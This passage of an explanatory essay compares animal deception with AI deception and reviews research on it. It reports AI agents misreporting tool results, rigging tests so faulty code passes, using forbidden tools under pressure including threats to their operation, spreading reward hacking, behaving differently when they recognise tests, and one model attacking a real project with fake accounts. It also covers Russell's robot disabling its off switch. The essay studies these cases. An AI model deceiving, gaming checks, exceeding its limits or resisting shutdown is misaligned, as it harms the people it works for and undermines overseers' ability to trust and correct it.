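- Perceiving includes knowing one's own limits, predicting how the world will respond, working out what others believe, and recognising one's situation, such as whether anyone is watching.
- Planning includes comparing strategies and sticking to one over many steps.
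- Performing includes persuading people and using software tools.

Nearly all of these abilities also make a model more useful. An agent that negotiates for a customer has to work out what the other side believes, and one that manages a project has to plan. This shared-process explanation for the ability to deceive is fairly convincing. Models' capacity to conceal their reasoning has also grown with their ability, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

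Chen and colleagues go further and argue that nobody could remove deception from an advanced AI system without damaging its intelligence. That may be true of the ability to deceive, but a model could keep the ability and seldom use it. They themselves say that deception occurs only when a system has the ability, an incentive from its training and a trigger in its surroundings, so two equally able models could deceive at very different rates.

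### Deceiving without instructions

Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models without telling any of them to deceive. In their basic game, the model chooses A or B and sends the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player chooses. The players' interests conflict, so a model can gain points by lying about its choice.

The researchers compared this with versions in which a lie should not help. In one, both players do best by cooperating. In another, every outcome is worth zero points. In a third, the other player chooses before the message arrives. Each model played each version 144 times.

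All 18 models misstated their choice in at least some versions, and they generally did so more often when it could benefit them. Models that reasoned better also tended to misstate their choice more often. Taylor and Bergen measured reasoning with two tests, one about causes and one about working out who is telling the truth.

This is the clearest evidence that more capable models are more inclined to deceive. Taylor and Bergen registered their design in advance, and the versions in which lying was pointless helped separate deception from random mistakes. A better reasoner may be more likely to notice that a false message would help. But lying for points in a game is more like bluffing in poker than defrauding an employer. Many of the models were also fairly old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 models, so the link may not hold among current models.

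Pham also ran both games without telling the models to deceive. In the safety evaluation, all four models chose to deceive every time, although they could have confessed. In the restaurant game, how often they deceived depended on the model and on how much the tourist trusted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended the wrong restaurant in 85 per cent of trials when the tourist trusted it fully and both could see their past conversations. The evaluation result is hard to interpret. The prompt told the model that it had harmful aims and listed the rewards for each outcome, so a model that was only playing its assigned role well would also have deceived every time.

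Researchers can also look for deception when the prompt gives a model no reason to deceive. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of who could contact whom, and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. They also asked a simpler question about part of the same chain. If a model got the long question wrong but the short one right, its wrong answer contradicted information it apparently had. Most models produced more of these contradictions as the questions got harder, and more capable models did not consistently produce fewer.

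However, a model that gets a long question wrong and a short one right may just lack the ability to answer the long one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't distinguish deception from a lack of ability, so they combined it with a measure of whether a model's errors lean in one direction. But a bias in the model's reasoning could also make its errors lean one way, without any aim to mislead.

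### Nine models at work

In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested deception in settings closer to paid work. They gave nine models 1,532 tasks from 28 fields, including clinical medicine, aviation safety and financial compliance. In tool-use tasks, an agent had to report what happened when it used software tools. In coding tasks, it had to write, change or test a program. In long tasks, it had to revise its earlier records or decisions as new facts arrived.

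An agent counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the situation in pursuit of its goal, for example by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file did not exist. In coding tasks, deception also included manipulating the tests so that a faulty program seemed to work. Another AI model, Claude Fable 5, judged the results, and it agreed with human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

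Each task had a neutral version and an "induced" version, which added pressure (such as a threat to replace the agent), an incentive, an opportunity to avoid detection, or a conflict between honesty and another goal. The two versions otherwise had the same facts and tools. The table shows how often each model deceived in the neutral version, then in the induced one.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
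|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% → 78% | 7% → 44% | 51% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 5% → 46% | 11% → 27% | 6% → 85% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 36% | 22% → 68% | 53% → 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |
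| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% → 27% | 2% → 11% | 33% → 94% |

Every model deceived more in the induced version of every type of task than in the neutral version, by an average of about 42 percentage points. Good behaviour in the neutral version did not reliably predict good behaviour in the induced one. Grok 4.5, for example, deceived in only 3 per cent of neutral long tasks but in nearly all the induced ones.

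Xu and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on the closest available capability benchmarks. In tool-use tasks, more capable models generally deceived less in the induced version. In coding, they showed a weak tendency to deceive more. In long tasks, most of the induced rates were too close to 100 per cent to show a relationship with capability.

Similarly capable models also deceived at different rates. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol had similar capability scores for long tasks, but one deceived in 94 per cent of the induced tasks and the other in 48 per cent. Xu and colleagues also found that Claude models deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability.

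Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training. In induced coding tasks, Claude Opus 5 deceived more than twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived half as often as the smaller V4-Flash. So a more capable model may deceive more or less than a less capable one from the same developer.

The table also gives some evidence that deceptiveness is not a single trait. Across the nine models, the induced rate in coding correlates at −0.17 with the rate in tool use and at −0.19 with the rate in long tasks, so models that deceive more in coding do not tend to deceive more in the other two. The rates in tool use and long tasks correlate at 0.56. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, but the two correlations with coding are far below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between capability benchmarks.

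Some of what *DECEPEVAL* counts as deception may have other causes. In one induced task, the agent's department told it to preserve an earlier conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that then hid contrary evidence deceived its readers, but it also did roughly what its employer had asked. In long tasks, an agent might fail to correct a record because it lost track of an update, which might explain part of the surprisingly high neutral rates for the Claude models, although the researchers checked that the relevant evidence could reach the agent.

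### Breaking rules under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured a related tendency, how often a model uses a tool that its instructions forbid. Its 979 scenarios covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and AI systems that copy themselves or gain resources. In each, the model had a safe tool and a harmful tool that was supposed to achieve the same result. The instructions ruled out the harmful tool and explained what damage it would do. The tools were simulated, so even a model without dangerous skills could choose the harmful one.

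The safe tool always returned an error, so a model could finish the task only by breaking the rule. The model then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about problems such as a deadline or a threat to its own operation. The researchers ran each scenario with six types of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests.

The 12 models used the forbidden tool in an average of 19 per cent of scenarios without pressure and 47 per cent with it. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both were leading models at the time, so a large difference in general ability can hardly explain the gap. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it either, because more than 99 per cent of the models' answers were correct when the researchers asked whether the tool was allowed.

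To measure general capability, Sehwag and colleagues used ratings from LMArena, where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. The correlation between capability and safety was about 0.10. (A caption suggests the correlation is with rule-breaking rather than safety, but it is close to zero either way.) With 12 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, which rules out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one in either direction.

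Using a forbidden tool also isn't deception, since a model can break a rule openly. And the results depended heavily on small details. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place, o4-mini's rate of using it rose from 16 to 59 per cent. That increase is far larger than most plausible differences in general capability would likely explain.

### Is there a general factor of good behaviour?

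If good behaviour were a single trait, one honesty score might predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such a trait in 192 models' responses to eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks contain 5,255 questions and measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, and tell the truth.

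The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, giving more weight to questions that separated models well. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis of capability benchmarks. Three factors accounted for 77 per cent:

- Refusal strictness is a tendency to refuse, whether or not a request is really harmful. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests did badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations from −0.67 to −0.77.
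- Truthfulness had almost no relation to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm combined a benchmark of health questions with one of harmful requests. It correlated with refusal strictness at 0.65.

A model can therefore be very strict about harmful requests without being any more truthful. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly decide between two factors and three. The name "truthfulness" is also not quite accurate, because one of that factor's two benchmarks tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The other, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model can fail TruthfulQA because it has learned something false, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it lies.

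These results differ, so they don't settle whether capability affects the propensity to deceive. Taylor and Bergen found that better reasoners misstated their choices more often. In *DECEPEVAL*, more capable models deceived more on some tasks and less on others, and in *PropensityBench* there was no clear relationship. Better reasoning may help a model notice when deception would be useful, while its training affects whether it deceives. In a game for points, a model has little reason not to deceive. Developers train models not to mislead the users they work for, but this training may be more effective for some tasks than for others.

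### Changing the behaviour without changing the model's ability

If training and circumstances matter this much, changing them should change how a model behaves even when its ability stays about the same. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments Anthropic ran on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

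Training a model directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Developers can therefore greatly reduce a propensity, but a better score on one test doesn't show that they have reduced it in general. The misbehaviour in these experiments also included more than deception.

But seeing other agents cheat can also make an agent more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour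 cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

As in Wheeler's capuchin experiment, ability can't explain the change, because an agent doesn't become more capable by watching a teammate cheat. But an agent can cheat without deceiving anyone, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut and saying so in its report. The experiments show how easily cheating spreads. Deception might spread in the same way, but we can't tell how fast from Vaid's figures.

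### When a model recognises the test

Newer models more often recognise that they are being tested, which makes it hard to compare their propensity to deceive with that of older models. Suppose two models both deceive in 5 per cent of cases when they recognise a test and in 20 per cent otherwise. The older model recognises 10 per cent of tests, so its measured rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5 per cent. The newer model recognises 80 per cent, so its measured rate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 per cent. The newer model appears less than half as deceptive, although both would deceive equally often in real use.

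In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. In October, it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes replaying the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both.

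Other evidence links capability to test recognition. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, cite research in which models trained to reason at length recognised tests 16 per cent more often than other models. An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that obvious set-ups can also make a model more careful. They gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks with an incentive to deceive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one at a time. Its deception rate fell from 59 to 19 per cent, and its refusal rate rose from 24 to 57 per cent. Many of its responses contained safety warnings, so the additions may have made the test easier to recognise.

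Recognising a test could also make a model deceive more. If it treats the scenario as fiction, it may deceive because the story seems to call for a villain. Test recognition can therefore raise or lower the measured rate of deception, so a falling rate does not necessarily mean that models deceive less outside tests.

The kinds of deception tested may also bias the comparison. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks related to deception, including tests of simple factual errors. All 50 test whether a model makes things up, but only nine test whether it leaves out something important, and only three cover misleading people with statements that are technically true. If more capable models switch from lying to leaving out important facts, they will score better on most benchmarks even if they mislead people just as often.

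### The lesson of ape language

The strongest objection to much of this research comes from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all worked at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper compares tests of AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

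In early research on ape language, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water" and "bird". This excited many researchers, who took it as evidence that apes could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest sequence had 16 signs and mostly repeated that he wanted an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

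Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has repeated four of the mistakes made then. It often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in language that exaggerates them.

In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out computer programs, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested using the website where the worker was hired, and had operated the browser. In another experiment, researchers counted how often models "hacked" a game of chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of games, which is hard to explain as innocent. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might just have been bad moves.

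Other experiments give a model two conflicting instructions and treat it as sinister when the model follows the wrong one. For example, researchers may tell a model to finish its work at all costs, then tell it to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing this with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavered as much over dessert, the shutdown result would be evidence of how it handles conflicting instructions, not of self-preservation. They also compare models to actors, since we don't conclude that someone who plays a gangster well is likely to hurt people off stage.

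If a scenario hints strongly that the model should deceive, a more capable model will deceive more often in the experiment because it is better at picking up hints and playing a role, even if it has no greater tendency to deceive elsewhere. Pham's safety evaluation and the induced tasks in *DECEPEVAL* that came close to telling the agent what to conceal are both open to this objection.

Some newer experiments avoid several of the four mistakes. Taylor and Bergen cite the critique and respond with a preregistered design, a theory of when deception should be advantageous, and versions of the experiment in which it shouldn't be. Xu and colleagues compare each induced task with a neutral one that contains the same facts. Their experiment still uses scripted scenarios, but it measures how much a specific change in circumstances alters a model's behaviour, and it doesn't assume that a model should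 never make a mistake.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model could learn deceptive strategies from human writing, or pursue a badly specified reward in ways its developers never intended, and they don't claim that scheming is unlikely in future models. The incident at their institute a year later is harder to dismiss as role-play, because the software project and its maintainer were real. In the replay, telling a model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Still, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so the incident is weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

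### Where does the goal come from?

Even a well-controlled experiment may not show why a model deceived. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and then conceal the trade. The concealment results from a coin toss rather than any expected gain, but someone who saw only those cases might call the program a liar.

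Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of falsehood. A model that has traded on inside information gains by denying it, whereas a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model favours the false denial but not the false confession, the benefit of misleading someone probably affects its answer. If it favours both, it may just be unreliable. Researchers should also examine the probabilities the model gives to each answer, because models usually pick their words partly at random, so they may produce a lie even when they gave it a lower probability than the truth.

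A model can pass this test without having come up with the goal itself. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote. Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure who receives an illegal tip. It often traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager. But the prompt supplied the role, the pressure and the tip, and changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. The prompt in Hagendorff's tasks also supplied the aim, so both experiments show that a model can work out how to deceive for a purpose, but not that it came up with the purpose itself.

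In Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of open models, some behaviour that looked deceptive did not come from the mechanism that other researchers had proposed. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a misleading answer. This suggests that at least some deception by language models is not just random error.

One reply is that the origin of the goal makes no difference to the person the model misleads. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define deception by its effect on people's beliefs. Shkolnikov agrees that deceptive behaviour, whatever its cause, can do harm.

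Where the goal comes from matters to a forecaster, however. If it has to come from a prompt, the amount of deception will depend mostly on what people ask models to do and the situations they put them in. If it comes from training, every copy of a model may have it. Chen and colleagues describe how training could produce such a goal. Developers reward what they can measure, such as a user's approval, and a model may learn to earn the reward by only appearing to have done the job. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which more capable agents often earned more of the measured reward while doing worse at what their designers wanted. Under rewards like these, more capable models could well deceive more, unless developers also get better at checking the models' work.

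## Does the animal pattern carry over to AI, and how far should it move a forecast?

Tests can show how existing AI models behave, but forecasters also want to know about models that nobody has built. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and Hadshar argue that animal evolution can help. If lineages with different starting points keep evolving the same trait, some pressure is probably driving them towards it, and the same pressure may act on AI.

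They picture the trait as the bottom of a basin. Only lineages that enter the basin tend to slide towards the bottom. For sharks and dolphins, the bottom is their streamlined body. To enter this basin, an animal has to hunt fish in a certain way and, it seems, have a backbone.

Convergence is a good guide inside the basin, where there is little room for a different outcome, but almost no guide outside it. Kulveit and Hadshar acknowledge that the basin's edge is often hard to find, so it may be unclear whether AI meets the conditions that a particular convergence depends on. They suggest two ways to find out. Researchers can look for the same trait in cultures, economies and technologies as well as in animals, because a trait that appears in very different systems probably needs few special conditions. They can also guess what pressure produces the trait, work out where else that pressure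 should apply, and check whether the trait appears there.

We can try such a check on intelligence. Kulveit and Hadshar mention the hypothesis that social competition drove its evolution, and note that primates, corvids, elephants, whales and dolphins are all social. Cuttlefish mostly live alone, yet they wait for better food and mislead rivals. So either this part of the bundle doesn't need a rich social life, or cuttlefish acquired it by a different route.

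Kulveit and Hadshar also question some of the convergences that AI researchers assume. Many arguments about AI risk are based on the assumption that intelligent systems will pursue their goals consistently. Most animals don't, perhaps because greater consistency would take more thought than it is worth, so to predict what an animal will do, we need to know its instincts and habits as well as its goals. A model would need to pursue its goals consistently to deceive people as part of a long-term plan, but not to lie during a single task.

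### What does deception depend on?

The essay *Contingency* recommends asking what a dangerous AI trait depends on. It uses trees as an example. Trees evolved many times, but only among vascular plants, which evolved once and have internal tissue for carrying water. Someone trying to prevent trees by removing every tall plant would fail if they missed one, so it would be safer to look for what tall plants need. The essay suggests that situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use, may depend on learning from data that the model's own actions produce.

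To deceive tactically, an animal needs someone to mislead, something to gain, and the ability to adjust its behaviour to the circumstances. AI models deal with people all the time and can easily vary what they write. Whether they have anything to gain depends on how developers train them and what people use them for.

The strength of the animal evidence also depends on how independent the cases are. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times. All these cases required ants, so they are weak evidence about what would evolve in a world without ants. A few convergences between distant lineages are usually better evidence than dozens between close relatives, although even distant relatives can use the same inherited mechanisms. By this standard, the resemblance between crows and apes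 is stronger evidence than the repeated rise of general intelligence within the primates.

*Convergence as Evidence* (Currie 2013) describes arguments from convergence as projecting a trait, together with its environment, from one lineage onto another. For capuchins, the trait would be false alarms, and the environment would be one where a few monkeys can monopolise food. It would be a mistake to project the false alarms without that environment.

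### What would each explanation predict?

We considered four reasons why abilities might occur together in animals, and each one leads to a different expectation about AI.

| Reason for the bundle in animals | What to expect from AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared process | The ability to deceive rises with planning and theory of mind, even if nobody rewards deception | Models that plan well and track beliefs but can't mislead anyone when told to |
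| Shared pressure | Deception appears where training or use rewards it | Equal rates of deception whether or not the model has anything to gain |
| Common inheritance | Models deceive much as people do, because they learned from human writing | A model that learned nothing from people but deceives in the same ways |
| Biased measurement | Nothing in particular | Nothing, since it makes no prediction about AI |

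Two papers give some general support for expecting brains and AI models to develop similar processes. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that as language and vision models perform better, their internal activity corresponds more closely to human brain activity, with diminishing returns. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that such similarities reflect a constraint on any system that has to predict the world with limited resources. An accident of biology or of engineering would not explain why evolution produced these similarities and engineers keep rediscovering them.

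That argument depends on the two cases being independent, but many AI models learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people took. Two systems can also behave alike in ordinary cases without working in the same way. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes image classifiers that usually agree with people about what is in a picture, but may confidently label an apple as a toaster after a change that looks like faint noise to us. Classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people, such as adding spikes to an elephant to turn it into a dinosaur.

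However, a shared process is quite plausible for the ability to deceive, even if a model works nothing like a crow's brain, because most of the skills a model needs to deceive are also needed for honest work. We can't infer from this how often a model will deceive.

The shared-pressure explanation addresses how often models deceive. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on studying animal behaviour with artificial agents, describes experiments by Dario Floreano and colleagues in which simple robots evolved ways of signalling to one another, and some evolved deceptive signals. This suggests that deception can emerge in very simple systems, so the paper recommends comparing how complex and flexible deception is, rather than whether it occurs.

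*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that artificial agents will develop the cognitive abilities of animals only if people give them the problems that animals face. If that is right, a model that faces other problems may acquire only some of those abilities. The workplace tests in the previous section partly fit the shared-pressure explanation, because every model deceived more when researchers added a reason to. The explanation fits less well where models misreported their work in neutral tasks, although some of those misreports may have been mistakes rather than deception.

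The same reasoning can also predict honesty. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI agents could converge on cooperative norms, much as social animals have, if they live in a society where cooperation benefits everyone. But in the model of cheats and cooperators, cooperation also gives deceivers somebody to exploit. If both arguments are correct, we should expect a mixture of honesty and deception.

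### When the common ancestor is us

Common inheritance is relevant to AI even though a model has no biological ancestors, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of excuses, bluffs and cover stories. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats human language as an extra environment that people and models share. On this view, we should expect aliens to work out arithmetic for themselves, but to learn about money and promises by studying us.

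If a model learned to deceive from human writing, it repeats the human case rather than adding a new one alongside apes and crows, just as cattle and deer count as one case of hooves. Two models from different companies are not two new cases either. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers freely adopt one another's improvements, which mixes the models' lines of descent.

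This weakens the argument from convergence, but it isn't reassuring. A model could still acquire planning, theory of mind and deception together because people have all three and write about them. The most informative test would be a capable system that learned entirely from simulated worlds, without human text. If it learned to deceive others when that was useful, it would be a much better candidate for a separate origin.

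### How does training differ from natural selection?

Developers train most AI models by gradient descent. A computer calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect its errors, adjusts all the numbers to reduce those errors, and repeats this many times. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Variations arise largely by chance, and those that help their owners leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent strengthens whatever improves the score that developers have chosen, while a mutation that makes an animal better at stealing can spread without anyone choosing it.

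Greater intelligence also has more drawbacks for an animal than for a developer. Shulman and Bostrom (*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2012) note that a cleverer animal may need more energy and take longer to mature, and that much of natural selection's power goes toward unrelated problems such as resisting parasites. A brain with these drawbacks may have to be useful in several ways at once to evolve, which could be one reason animal abilities occur together. A company, however, can pay for a system that does only one thing, such as AlphaGo.

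Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI anyway, because AI systems vary, some succeed better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. These are the minimal conditions for natural selection, which he says tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is more like domestication, because people decide which systems to continue with. Breeders often choose docile animals, so even fierce competition can favor docility.

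In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous, but argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that we are further from this than *Evolvable AI* suggests. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm.

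The comparison with domestication works less well for deception than for aggression. A breeder can easily see whether a dog bites, but a developer who rewards a model for reporting success may not be able to tell whether the report is true, and could favour deceptive models without meaning to. So controlling reproduction is not enough to select reliably for a trait that people can't check.

AI models also have no hunger, mates or rivals by default, so they lack most of the reasons animals have to deceive. But people can create other reasons by giving a model a target to meet, an opponent to bargain with or a test to pass.

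Language may also let an AI deceive with much less self-control than an animal needs. A jay that wants to mislead a thief may have to leave food alone until the thief has gone, whereas a language model can write a false sentence as easily as a true one, usually with nothing tempting in front of it. Keeping a false story consistent over weeks of work would still be hard. We should therefore expect simple lies from AI models before long deceptions, but either could appear before a model has all the abilities of an ape.

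### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence is only a means to an end and no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. They think people wrongly associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce. They add that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, since they did not go through natural selection.

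Zador and LeCun support this with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are very intelligent but live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. The elephants are better evidence because the sexes are unlikely to differ enough in intelligence to explain the contrast. But these are brief observations about two species, not a systematic comparison.

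In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, replied that a machine can act dangerously without a drive to dominate. He imagines a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off first, with probability e, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If success is worth 1, leaving the person alone gives the robot an expected reward of 1 − e, and pressing the button gives it 1. The robot should therefore press the button however small e is, even though it has no survival instinct. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to protect themselves and gain power.

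LeCun answered that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards. In Russell's example, a penalty of k for pressing the button would reduce the reward to 1 − k, so the robot would press it only if k were less than e. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they might retaliate. Russell objected that companies do give powerful systems the wrong objectives, citing Facebook, which LeCun had said no longer maximised clicks. LeCun saw Facebook's change as evidence that people can correct their mistakes.

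Deception can also serve almost any goal. A model whose goal is to finish a task, win a game or stay in use may benefit if somebody believes something false. For example, if an undetected lie gains 1 point and a detected one loses 5, lying gains points on average whenever the chance of detection is below one in six. Even so, a model may not learn to lie, because training may never reward a lie, or may teach the model to be honest even when lying would help it.

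Even if Zador and LeCun are right about dominance, their argument does little to rule out deception. Animals often deceive others they can't dominate, as Wheeler's low-ranking capuchins illustrate. A model that people can correct or switch off is also in the weaker position, so deception may be more useful to it than force.

### Would we see the bundle in our own ancestors anyway?

Arguments from evolution to AI can also go wrong because the people making them necessarily live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Some philosophers and engineers had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom asked what would follow if intelligence were extraordinarily hard to evolve, and appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The intelligent inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced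 them. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody exists to observe the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

Convergent evolution partly avoids the observation selection effect, because our own ancestors had to become intelligent for us to exist, but crows and octopuses did not. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which humans did not need either. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

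This calculation assumes that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers. Under a rival approach, our existence is also evidence for theories on which many observers exist. That makes it almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, whatever biologists discover. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

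Observation selection mainly weakens the evidence for a bundle that comes from apes. If a mind like ours can evolve only from animals that plan, control themselves and understand others, then any such mind will find all these abilities among its ancestors, even if they hardly ever occur together elsewhere. If outwitting companions helped to drive the growth of primate brains, the same would be true of deception. Living apes share much of that ancestry with us, so they are weaker evidence for a general bundle than ravens are.

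The effect doesn't explain most comparisons between other species, because our existence did not require that capuchins give false alarms, or that primates which use tools more also deceive more. The effect also doesn't change what researchers find when they test AI models.

Still, all these animals may have inherited the same lucky start. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had a primitive nervous system, which might have been unusually easy to build on. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, it may be a hard step up from the intelligence of a crow or an octopus, or the early nervous system that humans and octopuses inherited may have been exceptional.

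If the ancestor was exceptional, the bundle could depend on something that AI models lack. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that animals that behave alike may think in different ways, some of which may be hard to extend. Chess programs, for example, beat people with methods that have little use outside chess.

### A worked forecast

We can estimate roughly how much the animal evidence should change a forecast by imagining a forecaster who knows nothing about AI models. The forecaster wants to know how likely a new, generally competent system is to be able to deceive flexibly, even if nobody trained it to. They count four clever lineages (apes, capuchins, corvids and cuttlefish) and assume for now that all four deceive flexibly.

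Four out of four doesn't mean that the next case is certain. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate. It treats every possible frequency as equally likely before any evidence comes in. After s successes in n cases, the probability of success in the next case is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With four successes in four cases, this is 5/6, or 0.83. That would be a reasonable figure for another clever lineage of animals, but AI may not belong in the same class. Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to its belonging there, and would otherwise treat deception as a coin toss. The forecast is then:

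0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.67

The animal evidence therefore raises the forecast from 0.50 to 0.67. This counts cuttlefish as flexible deceivers, which they may not be if they respond only to where their rivals are. If they are counted as a failure, there are three successes in four cases, so the rule gives 4/6, or 0.67, and the forecast falls to 0.58. If the forecaster leaves cuttlefish out because the evidence is too unclear, there are three successes in three cases, and the forecast is 0.65.

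| Evidence from animals | Laplace's rule | Forecast if AI has a 25% chance of belonging | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of four lineages deceive | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Three of three | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Three of four | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Removing one animal lineage changes the forecast less than revising the probability that AI belongs in the same class as the animals. That probability is mostly a matter of judgement, and it should be higher for someone who favours the shared-process explanation. For someone who thinks that models simply learn deception from human writing, the number of animal lineages is nearly irrelevant, although their forecast might still be high.

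### How choosing clever animals inflates the figure

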